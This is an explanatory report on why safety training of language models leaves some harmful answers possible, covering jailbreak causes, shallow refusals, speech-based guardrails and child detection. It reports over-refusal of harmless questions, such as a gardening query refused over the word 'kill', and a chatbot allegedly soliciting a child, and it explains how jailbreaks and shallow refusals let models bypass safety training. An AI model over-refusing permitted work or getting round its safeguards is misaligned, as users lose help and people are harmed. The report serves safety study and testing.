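A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, which includes recipes and bedtime stories but also threats and instructions for dangerous things. This training gives it little tendency to refuse anything. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two models that had received no safety training. They used another language model, GPT-4, to judge the answers, and found that Meta's Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6 percent of the time and Google's Gemma-7B 85.4 percent.

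Employees or contractors then write sample questions with the answers the model should give, including refusals, and the maker adjusts the model's parameters until it produces similar text. These examples teach the model what a refusal sounds like, but they can cover only a small part of what people will ask.

Next, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The raters may be people or another language model, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that makers typically use both. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score, called the reward. In the most common version, the gap between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters prefer a refusal to a forbidden answer 95 times in 100, the gap is log(95/5), or about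 2.9. At 77 times in 100, it falls to log(77/23), or about 1.2.

Finally, the model writes many answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without any restraint, the model would tend to drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The maker therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from where they stood before this stage. (A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, works from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same kind of penalty built in.)

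### Why forbidden answers become rarer but don't vanish

The penalty leads to a simple formula for what ideal training would produce. For a single question, the training looks for the probabilities p(y) of all the possible answers y that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The sign Σ means "add up over all answers", so the first part is the average reward. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values p₀(y), and is zero if they haven't moved. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized.

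At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its worth at answer y is r(y) − β(log[p(y)/p₀(y)] + 1). The derivation in *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets this equal to a single constant for every answer, solves for p(y), and chooses the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

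p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where

- x is the question, along with everything else in the model's input, such as the maker's instructions and the conversation so far;
- y is one possible answer;
- p₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave that answer before this stage of training;
- p(y | x) is the probability that it gives the answer afterward;
- r(x, y) is the reward for the answer;
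- β is a positive number, chosen by the maker, that keeps the model closer to its starting point the larger it is;
- exp(r(x, y)/β) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r(x, y)/β; and
- Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language-model researchers, who largely rediscovered it.

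*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as one that "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward". The base policy is the set of starting probabilities. An exponential can be tiny but never zero, so an answer that was possible before training remains possible afterward, however low its reward.

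Suppose that before this stage, 20 percent of a model's answers to some question are off-policy. Raters strongly prefer a refusal, and the reward gap is 5β. The odds of an off-policy answer start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so the off-policy share falls to about 0.17 percent. If the same request is worded in an unfamiliar way, the reward model is less certain and the gap is only 2β. Training then multiplies the same starting odds by exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the off-policy share falls only to about 3.3 percent.

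| Reward gap | Off-policy answers after training | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| 2β | 3.3% | 1 in 31 |
| 5β | 0.17% | 1 in 600 |
| 10β | 0.0011% | 1 in 88,000 |

These figures are illustrative and assume that all forbidden answers earn one reward, all permitted answers earn another, and the rephrased question also starts at 20 percent. If β were 0.6, the two gaps would correspond to raters preferring a refusal roughly 95 and 77 times in 100. A clear majority wanted the model to refuse in both cases, yet the model gives a forbidden answer to the rephrased question about 19 times as often.

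The starting probability matters too. If a long, friendly chat raised it from 20 to 60 percent, a gap of 5β would leave 1 percent of answers off-policy, about six times as many as at 20 percent. Such a rise is another way to describe what may have happened to the toys.

Real training only approximates the formula. It stops before reaching the ideal, and because all answers share the same parameters, a change that fixes one can disturb another. The software that picks each word may also discard the least likely candidates, so some answers do disappear in practice. Still, published results usually report a reduction in the problem rather than an end to it. According to OpenAI figures that Wei and colleagues cite, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5.

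### When the model's aims compete

Jailbreaks are prompts that people design to get past safety training. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons they work, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and both can also affect people who aren't trying to get past the training.

Objectives compete because makers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow the user's instructions, and stay within the safety rules all at once. These aims agree on most questions, but they can conflict when a child asks a toy for an exciting, realistic story about a pirate's cannon. The model has to follow the instruction while treating the subject carefully. Raters will have rewarded vivid stories thousands of times and cautious ones about cannons perhaps never. Because the reward for an answer combines helpfulness and safety, a strong enough reward for helpfulness reduces the model's preference for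 leaving out dangerous details.

To test their explanation, Wei and colleagues wrote prompts that exploited one cause or the other and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 percent of the harmful requests, including all 32 that came from the companies' own safety testing. When the researchers replaced the key part of some prompts with something innocuous, those prompts stopped working, which supports the proposed causes. These results come from determined attacks on models that are now years old, so they indicate little about what a family would hear today.

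Their prediction that larger models would not settle the competition between aims has held up better. They argued that the conflict comes from what the training rewards, not from a lack of ability. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes "a prominent hypothesis" and added that researchers don't fully understand why safeguards fail under certain attacks.

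### Personality settings

Makers of voice assistants can add another aim by giving the product a personality. An assistant instructed to be funny and rude is more likely to insult people than a bland one, and its safety training has to work against those instructions.

Amazon launched the Sassy style for Alexa+ on March 12, 2026, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus just got an 'unfiltered' personality* (2026). Sassy therefore probably did not cause the sarcastic argument about a light in January. Amazon describes each style as a combination of five qualities: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humor. Directness ranges from diplomatic to blunt, and humor from subtle wit to overt sarcasm. Sassy is described as including "occasional censored profanity".

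Engadget's *Alexa+ can now swear, thanks to a new personality style* reports that its reviewer tried to make Alexa swear and got nothing stronger than "damn" and "hell". HotHardware reports that Alexa also uses bleeped versions of a stronger word. Neither would break Amazon's rules, which allow censored swearing in this style. One reviewer's attempts can't establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with the style staying within its limits.

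Amazon seems to have reduced the conflict by allowing mild swearing. Censoring particular words is also fairly easy because software can search the finished reply for them, though Engadget's reviewer didn't know how Amazon does it. The ban on targeted personal attacks is harder to enforce in a style meant to have "razor-sharp wit", because a word list can't separate a joke about someone's shopping from a cruel remark about their weight. The language model has to distinguish them each time, under instructions that favor the joke.

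Amazon says the styles change Alexa's tone but not its capabilities. However, a language model receives the tone instructions together with the question, and they can affect more than tone. A tester could check for this by asking the same risky questions several times in both the Sassy and Sweet styles.

The style is also set per device, not per person. T3's *We've just reached peak AI* points out that an Echo in the office can be brief and precise while the one in the den swears. Amazon requires a security check in its app before anyone can turn Sassy on, but the check covers only the person changing the setting, not everyone who is later in the room with the device. Reports differ on how far the block for children extends. Engadget writes that Sassy won't work if the account has an active Amazon Kids profile, while ConsumerAffairs says the block applies to kid-enabled devices and advises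 parents to check each shared one.

A more serious allegation concerns Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, which Tesla installs in some of its cars. In October 2025, Farah Nasser, a former broadcaster in Toronto, told CBC News that Grok had asked her 12-year-old son for nude pictures during a conversation about soccer. MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) relays the CBC's report. The boy had chosen a personality called Gork, described as a lazy male. Nasser said the "not safe for work" setting was off, but so was kids mode. Accardi's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* reports that the boy had earlier asked about the sugar in his sister's dessert and got a normal answer.

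The CBC could not verify the conversation, so the case rests on one family's account, although the broadcaster considered it credible enough to report. Tesla didn't respond to the CBC's questions, and xAI sent what appeared to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies." Under its terms, Grok isn't directed at children under 13, but that doesn't explain why a conversation about soccer would take such a turn with a user of any age when adult content was switched off.

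If the account is accurate, Gork's personality is an obvious possible cause. Instructions to be crude or provocative raise the starting probability of crude replies, so more of them occur despite the same safety training. But nobody outside xAI knows what Gork's instructions are, and a fault in speech recognition or in the adult-content setting could also have contributed.

Common Sense Media's testers later reported that Grok's kid mode didn't appear to work and that the chatbot didn't effectively identify which users were children or teenagers. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programs, told Klein (2026), in *'Grok' Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*, that Grok's makers had designed it to be provocative and edgy, and called this "a feature, not a bug". X, which runs the chatbot, didn't respond to a request for comment. The assessment covers Grok in general, not the version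 in Tesla's cars, so it makes Nasser's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it. It also suggests that the makers of Grok and Alexa+ wanted different levels of provocation, a difference that safety training wouldn't resolve.

### Questions outside the training

A model can also give a forbidden answer when its aims don't conflict, because its safety training fails to carry over to the question. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied collection of text and its safety rules from a much smaller one. It can therefore handle many kinds of question that never appeared in its safety training, and it may answer them as if no rule applied.

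Suppose the training examples teach a model to refuse when a child asks, "How do I light a match?" A real 4-year-old might instead ask how to make the little stick go orange. A capable language model would probably recognize that the questions are the same, at least well enough to answer. Whether it would also refuse depends on how well the training carries over to different wording. Adults write most of the examples and most of the tests, and they may not think to include the way a young child would ask.

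A list of manual overrides has a similar gap, but the list has no effect on any question outside its entries, as Amazon discovered with Harris. Safety training becomes less reliable gradually as questions get more unusual. A slightly unusual question may still get a refusal nearly every time, and a very unusual one only sometimes. This makes the gap harder to find, since a tester who tries an odd wording once will often hear the correct refusal.

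Wei and colleagues warned that making models larger could widen this gap, because a larger model understands more kinds of input and its safety training has to cover them too. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental evidence of mismatched generalization and attributes the problem to limited safety data, which can lead a model to learn the patterns in its training examples too narrowly.

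### Refusals that hang on the first few words

Even when a model detects a forbidden question, its refusal can be fragile. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

These openings alone prevented most harmful answers. When the researchers made versions of Llama and Gemma without safety training begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The models had learned this pattern from ordinary text, in which people who write those words seldom go on to do what they just declined to do.

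Safety training can therefore achieve most of its purpose by changing only the opening of a reply, and it seems to do so. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that safety-trained and untrained models gave to the next token at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed mainly over the first few tokens. If a reply had already begun as a harmful answer, the chance that the trained model would continue it rose quickly from near zero to more than 50 percent.

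The training stages described above help explain this. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because it is unnatural to write half a forbidden answer and then apologize. The reward stage grades the model on its own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely begins a forbidden answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a reason that would apply even if every example contained a long refusal. A model learns most from words it predicted badly. Once a reply begins with "I'm sorry, but I", the model already assigns a high probability to "can't help with that", so it learns very little from the rest of the refusal. The paper argues that the underlying weakness extends beyond the opening, because at any point a model tends to continue in the direction its reply has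 already taken.

The first words of a product's reply therefore matter even if nobody is trying to break it. A language model picks its words by probability, so it will occasionally open with something other than its usual refusal and continue from there. That could explain why the Alilo bunny's replies varied, although nobody has tested this. A toy maker that wants every reply to sound eager might also unintentionally make the usual opening of a refusal less likely.

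Customizing a model can also weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which further training on harmless material sometimes made a model less safe. In their own experiment, training on harmful examples changed the opening tokens the most. A company that retrains a supplier's model to talk like a teddy bear should therefore repeat the safety tests instead of relying on the supplier's results.

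These findings came from small models of 2023 and 2024, but later work has mostly confirmed them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow". Other researchers have found that a small part of a network can produce its refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies in which 5 percent of a model's neurons accounted for more than 90 percent of the causal effect on safety, and in which a single neuron was enough to bypass the guardrails.

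*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying sets of parameters from safety-trained models into versions of the same models without safety training. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious requests as copying the attention layers, which connect tokens to one another. But copying additional blocks sometimes made refusals less frequent, so the effects are not simply additive. One of the studies in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* instead emphasizes 50 attention components in Llama models. The studies may disagree because they used different methods and models.

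Models that reason before they answer may have a related weakness. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks an internal signal linked to refusal and associates a drop in that signal at the start of reasoning with unsafe answers to harmful questions. On harmless questions, the signal still dropped noticeably in one model but stayed fairly stable in another, so a drop alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

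The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that evidence from selected models and settings fits the idea of shallow safety training, and that some refusal behavior seems to sit in identifiable parts of a network. But it denies that this makes safety as a whole "merely an appended filter". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports that view. It found that a model's internal state signals harm more clearly as a harmful answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing it, so the model may have the information it needs to stop but fail to use it.

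### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train on broader examples. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which a reply begins as a harmful answer and then turns back to a refusal, and training on these often made models noticeably more robust against common attacks. Makers could apply the same idea to unfamiliar wording by collecting questions from children, people who speak other languages, and customers who phrase things oddly.

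*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger measured improvement from presenting training examples in stages. The researchers took unsafe answers and measured how much less likely each successive token was under the safety-trained model than under an untrained one. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability rose from 3.3 with the baseline training to 9.0 with the staged version, which means a typical token went from about 27 times less likely to about 8,100 times less likely. This result concerns unsafe answers that are already under way, so it doesn't show that such answers begin less often. It also doesn't measure whether the model became more reluctant to answer harmless questions.

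Another approach, used in *ShallowDefend*, is to have the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it answers. The decision controls the answer. The training's effect is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades once the answer starts. This removes the dependence on a few opening words, but writing an assessment takes time, and the delay matters more in a spoken conversation than in a text chat.

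Software could also check the model again partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* does this by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which makes the model's internal signal of harm much easier to read. In a voice assistant, this check can still come too late, like any filter that interrupts speech.

A separate filter doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If it misses one forbidden answer in ten, and its mistakes are independent of the model's, the 0.17 percent in the worked example falls to 0.017 percent. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because the same wording can mislead both. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simpler filter can't recognize everything the model can process. But a filter that capable costs nearly as much to run as the model.

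Filters also block permitted answers, and because forbidden answers are rare, even an accurate filter can block many more permitted answers than forbidden ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of every million answers are forbidden, and that the filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 90 forbidden answers and 9,999 permitted ones, or about 111 permitted answers for each forbidden one. The maker could loosen the filter, but it would then miss more of the 100 forbidden answers.

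Stricter training has a similar drawback, as the formula shows. Halving β doubles every reward gap relative to it. The rephrased question with a gap of 2β now has a gap of four times the new β, and its off-policy share falls from 3.3 to about 0.46 percent. But the reward model also wrongly favors some refusals. Suppose someone asks how to kill the weeds on a patio, and the word "kill" leads the reward model to prefer a refusal by 2β. If refusals started at 5 percent, they rise to 28 percent after training with the original β. The same halving of β raises them to 74 percent, so the assistant usually refuses a harmless question.

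A model can be safe without this over-refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that how much usefulness a model loses to safety depends on how its makers train it and how researchers measure it, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. In the weed example, better training data would help more than any choice of β, because the over-refusal comes from a reward model that fails to distinguish gardening from violence.

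Borderline questions remain difficult even for methods designed to protect refusals. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) discusses earlier defenses that guard the first two or five tokens of a reply. These defenses often needed hand-tuned settings, and their decisions on borderline questions were unstable.

A maker can avoid some of these all-or-nothing decisions by training the model to give partial answers. If a parent asks what happens when a child swallows too many painkillers, a refusal could do harm. The assistant can tell the parent to call a poison center or an ambulance at once, and leave out details that would help someone plan an overdose. When a child asks for a challenge, the assistant can suggest a safe one.

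Partial answers are harder to get right than refusals, because the model has to decide which part is safe. Kumma got this wrong in its reply about matches, which gave a warning and then instructions. Raters can also disagree more easily about partial answers than about plain refusals, which narrows the reward gap that the training depends on. A maker that moves to partial answers therefore needs to grade each reply twice, once for what it disclosed and once for whether it helped.

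## Are guardrails weaker in speech than in text?

Most of the safety-training research described above used typed questions. When someone speaks, an assistant can also mishear the words or miss what only the voice reveals, such as the speaker's age. In recent experiments, several leading models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. They did worse in speech on some subtler tasks, and most of them rarely changed their answers when the speaker was a child.

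### Two ways to build a talking assistant

In the older design, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The language model works only with text, so its safety training on typed questions should carry over as long as the transcript is right. The maker can also filter the transcript before the model receives it and the reply before anyone hears it.

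The chain keeps only the words of the question. "I'm fine" looks the same in a transcript whether the speaker is cheerful or crying. Engineers can restore some of the lost information. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, tested Claude through a developer interface that doesn't accept sound, so they sent it a transcript with measurements of the speaker's pitch, loudness, speed and pauses.

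In the newer design, a single model takes in and produces sound. It can in principle detect that a speaker is crying, and it can respond faster because it skips the conversions to and from text. It can still misunderstand a question, but there is no transcript in which to spot the mistake. To use a text-based filter, the maker needs another program to transcribe the conversation, which brings back the risk of recognition errors. The model's safety training also has to work on sounds, not just written words.

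Some models combine the two designs by taking in sound but writing the reply as text, which a separate module then speaks. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared written and spoken replies to the same harmful requests. MiniCPM-o 2.6, which has a separate speech module, gave unsafe answers 67.4 percent of the time in writing and 67.8 percent in speech. For Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which generates the sound itself, the rate rose from 66.2 percent in writing to 72.9 percent in speech. The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests producing sound directly can weaken a guardrail.

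### What assistants mishear

Speech recognition used to be a serious weakness. In *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019) recorded 46 people saying the names of the 50 most dispensed drugs in the United States and played the recordings to three assistants. Google Assistant recognized 84 percent of the generic names, Siri 51 percent and Alexa 46 percent. Alexa treated a short pause as a break between words, so it transcribed "losartan" as "low sarten", and a guardrail that searched the transcript for the drug's name would have missed it.

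Foreign accents made recognition worse for Alexa and Siri. Across brand and generic names, Alexa recognized 53 percent from speakers with Canadian accents and 42 percent from those with foreign accents. Siri recognized 57 and 49 percent, respectively. Google Assistant showed no significant difference between the two groups.

These assistants have changed a great deal since 2019, but accents still cause trouble. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, to check computer-generated speech for a safety test, and discarded any clip in which it got more than 5 percent of the words wrong. This removed 6.8 percent of the Indian English clips and 9.2 percent of the African English clips, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent across several varieties of Chinese. The size of the gap within English is unclear because some of the errors may have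 come from the artificial voices and the researchers give no figure for American or British English.

A misheard question can also make an assistant look safer than it is. For *RedVox*, a test with real voices, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) counted answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. These made up 9.9 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which had the fewest unsafe answers of the eight models tested. If it had understood these requests, it would presumably have refused some and given unsafe answers to others. GPT-realtime-2 also showed the largest difference between native and non-native speakers of English, apparently because it misunderstood non-native speakers more often, but only 5 of the 18 English speakers were native.

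None of these studies reports an error rate for children's speech, although children are the main users of talking toys. The volunteers in the drug-name study were 34 years old on average, and the speakers in *RedVox* were researchers.

### Why a spoken answer is hard to take back

An assistant can't retract speech once it has played, so a filter has to check spoken output beforehand, while the user waits in silence.

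The chain of programs has an advantage here because a language model can write much faster than people talk. Suppose that a model writes 50 words a second, and that a filter must wait for a complete 15-word sentence and then takes 0.2 seconds to judge it. The first sentence is ready to play after half a second. Saying it at 150 words a minute takes 6 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to write and check the next one, so the user waits only at the start.

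The same filter would be far more awkward for a model that generated sound only as fast as the loudspeaker played it. Waiting for the first full sentence would mean more than 6 seconds of silence. The maker could instead play the reply immediately and let the filter follow a second behind, but the listener would then hear two or three words before the filter could stop them. (These figures are invented, and a model that generates sound faster than it plays has less of a problem.)

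Checking a few words at a time shortens the wait but gives the filter less context. "The matches are" could continue with "for grown-ups only" or "in the top drawer", and a filter that checks only those first three words can't determine which will follow.

One spoken reply that Lee and colleagues recorded from OpenAI's assistant began, "Let me check something real quick." A system could check the rest of its answer while playing a stock opening phrase like this, although nothing in the study shows that OpenAI's assistant did.

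### The same requests, typed and spoken

Researchers can test whether speech itself weakens a guardrail by giving a model the same harmful request in text and in speech. Wang and colleagues did this in a task with 8,708 items in English and Chinese. They used clear artificial speech and a second set of recordings with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. The table shows how often five models refused the English requests or steered them to something safe.

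| Model | Typed | Clear speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

The share of remaining answers is an upper limit on the share that were unsafe. For Gemini 3 Pro, that limit is 17.5 percent for typed requests and 7.9 percent for clear speech, so speech was safer than text.

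The result was very different when users asked a model to repeat, reformat or save a secret such as a password or account number. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 24 percent of cases when the request was typed and 78 percent when it was in clear speech. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 69 percent in text to 90 percent in speech, while Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni disclosed secrets slightly less often in speech. The benchmark counts every such disclosure as a failure, but a maker's rules might allow an assistant to read a user's own account number back. Doing so aloud is still risky if guests are in the room.

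Savoldi and colleagues found a more general weakness in speech. They tested eight models on 3,414 entries that 26 people recorded or wrote in five languages. The entries included requests for dangerous help and stereotypes about social groups. Depending on the model, between 10 and 44 percent of the answers to spoken requests were unsafe or borderline. Among the freely available models, harmful answers were generally most common for speech and least common for text.

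In the spoken version of that comparison, a person said something harmful aloud and then typed a follow-up such as "Do you agree with this statement?" The text version put both parts in one message, so some of the difference may come from splitting the request. Adding even a clip of silence or background noise to a typed request raised the share of unsafe or borderline answers, by up to 20 percentage points in a model called Voxtral. The clip added no information about the request, so the model's safety training seems to have been less reliable whenever a message contained any audio.

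The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Stereotypes made up almost a third of the entries in *RedVox*, and models often gave borderline answers to those instead of refusing. Qwen3-Omni did fairly well in both studies. The direction of the gap also depends on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to spoken prompts than to typed ones, while Qwen2 tended to do the opposite, though the differences were small.

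Language had a clearer effect. Across all the models and formats in *RedVox*, 5.1 percent of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0 percent in the other four languages. Savoldi and colleagues also reviewed the documentation for 38 speech models and found that only 11 reported safety tests and named the languages tested, in most cases only English.

### When a spoken reply leaves out the important part

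A guardrail can also fail by leaving something out. Lee and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with an account of a fight over borrowed perfume, in which the speaker ended up at the bottom of a staircase with a bump on the forehead and a scraped elbow. They gave the account to each of four assistants 30 times through its voice interface and 30 times as text.

In text, every reply told the user to get medical care. In speech, Claude and Gemini did so 25 times out of 30, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times. British medical guidance says to encourage anyone who is worried after a head injury to seek medical advice immediately, so this was an important omission. The answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent, though the omission breaks no stated rule.

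The drops for Grok and GPT are much too large to be due to chance. The smaller drops are less certain. If voice made no difference to Claude, all five omissions would still fall in the spoken replies by chance about one time in 38.

Spoken replies tend to be shorter, which may partly explain the missing advice. Gemini's median reply fell from 404 words in text to 44 in speech. The researchers argue that length can't fully explain the omissions, because GPT's median reply was about equally long in both. But GPT's spoken replies varied widely in length, and those without the advice had a median of 26 words, compared with 140 for those with it. Brevity may therefore explain more of the omissions than the overall medians suggest.

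The test also stopped after one reply, but a person in a spoken conversation might ask a question before giving advice. GPT asked about the user's safety in 15 spoken replies and 4 written ones, while Gemini asked in 8 spoken replies and 28 written ones, so later turns wouldn't necessarily supply what the first reply left out.

### Are newer models closing the gap?

The guardrails of the best current models seem little or no weaker in speech than in text when requests are plainly harmful. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 10 percent of all requests in *RedVox*. Qwen3-Omni, a later model from the same developer, gave unsafe answers to 3 percent and was much less affected by added sound.

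But a newer model isn't always safer. Voxtral is about a year newer than Qwen2-Audio and gave unsafe answers 21 percent of the time. Han and colleagues gave spoken requests to two versions of MiniCPM-o and collected written replies. The older version was unsafe in 67.4 percent of cases and the newer one in 77.3 percent. The missing medical advice also shows that a gap remained in leading commercial assistants in July 2026.

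### Smart glasses and the person at risk

An assistant in smart glasses can see what the wearer sees and advise on what to do next. In October 2026, Han and colleagues published a test of ten models that could serve as such assistants. They combined short first-person videos with harmful spoken requests, producing 2,902 samples in each setting, and sorted the requests by who might get hurt.

Unsafe answers were often most common when a request could harm the wearer. Google's Gemma 4 E4B gave unsafe answers to 63 percent of these requests and 51 percent of those that could harm someone in view. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the rates were 18 and 11 percent, but its highest rate, 22 percent, was for requests that didn't identify a victim. Gemini 3 Flash had nearly equal rates for the wearer and for people in view.

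Every request was harmful by design, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they do show that an overall refusal rate can hide a weakness. The researchers also asked the models separately what the user intended and who might get hurt. Gemini 3 Flash identified the danger in 84 percent of the requests that threatened someone in view but only 47 percent of those that threatened the wearer. The researchers suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. That is reasonable when an adult wants to try a difficult climb, but not when the user is a 6-year-old.

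### Does a child's voice change the answer?

Han and colleagues tested whether the speaker's voice affects how often a model gives unsafe answers. They used one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and about 290 requests, a tenth of their set. They generated each request in five voices that differed in apparent age and sex, and kept everything else the same. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 68.3 to 72.1 percent, with no statistically significant difference between any two voices. When the request could harm the speaker, each child voice got unsafe answers 80.6 percent of the time, no less often than the adult voices.

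If the model were more careful with children, the child voices should have produced clearly fewer unsafe answers. With so few requests, the test could have missed a difference of a few points, but a difference that small would hardly protect a child. The test also covered only one fairly small model. That model should have refused these requests from adults too.

Wang and colleagues instead asked questions in a child's voice that are fine for an adult, such as how to drill a hole in a wall with a power drill. To get credit, a model had to mention the child and then warn, decline or suggest an adult's help. The researchers also played each model the same recordings and asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

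| Model | Recognized the child when asked | Took the child into account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% |

The models could usually identify the speaker as a child, but they often answered as if to an adult, even though their instructions included a reminder that the right answer might depend on who was speaking. A cautious answer that didn't mention the child received no credit, but this strict scoring doesn't explain the results, because GPT-4o-Audio, which OpenAI has since deprecated, gave a direct answer every time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 60 percent of cases.

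Gemini 3 Pro took the child into account 39.5 percent of the time when the voice was the only clue, and 85 percent of the time when the researchers gave it the question as text and added "The speaker is a child." It could evidently respond appropriately to a child's question but often didn't when it had only the voice to go on. The child voices were artificial, and real children, who hesitate and mispronounce words, may be harder to recognize.

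### What this means for child profiles

A maker therefore can't rely on a language model to detect that a speaker is a child and adjust its answers. A child profile is more dependable because it can state the speaker's age in the model's written instructions and switch off features whatever the model does. Toy makers can assume that every speaker is a child, though PIRG's tests suggest that a model can stop applying that assumption in a long conversation.

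However, the profile has to be on, and Amazon's engineers report that customers rarely switch to it. A separate program could listen for children's voices and turn the profile on automatically, but it would make mistakes. Suppose that children ask 100 of a household's 1,000 questions and that the program correctly classifies 90 percent of the questions from each age group. It would flag 90 of the children's questions and miss 10, but it would also flag 90 of the adults' questions. Half of the flagged questions would therefore come from adults, who would get needless refusals.

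Google's speakers filter answers for guests by default, which avoids some of this guesswork but may give an adult visitor an overcautious answer.

Even if an assistant recognized speakers perfectly, a profile that depends on who is speaking would stay off when an adult speaks and a child is only listening. Wang and colleagues had an adult ask for things such as the most graphic scenes in horror films while a child was audible in the background. Gemini 3 Pro detected the child 84.5 percent of the time when asked, but took the child into account in only 42.5 percent of its answers.

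## How are voice assistants tested, and how many questions are enough?

The experiments with children's voices used prepared recordings and models that the researchers could run freely. Testing a speaker in someone's home is harder, because the tester can't see which part of the system answered and has to decide how many times to ask. Testers mostly collect reports from users, read out a fixed script, give people realistic tasks, or have a language model score large numbers of conversations. These methods measure different things, and not all of them can produce a failure rate.

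### What users notice

People often learn of a kind of failure only when a user reports it. In an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2016), the physician Eleni Linos describes trying out Siri with colleagues. When she said that she wanted to commit suicide, Siri referred her to a prevention hotline. When she said that she had been raped, Siri replied that it didn't know what she meant. Linos said that this "jolted us and inspired us to study this rigorously."

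Two remarks to Siri were enough to expose a gap that Apple had apparently overlooked. They couldn't show whether other assistants had the same gap, whether Siri would have understood a different wording, or how often it failed. An assistant's maker is better placed to calculate a failure rate. Amazon knew that customers had asked Alexa 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris, and it could have counted the bad answers if it had kept them.

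### Reading from a script

Miner, Milstein, Linos and colleagues (2016) turned their observation into a scripted test in *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence*. They read nine short statements and questions to 68 phones, which ran 77 copies of four assistants: Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana. They scored each answer on whether the assistant recognized the problem, used respectful language, and gave a specific contact such as a helpline.

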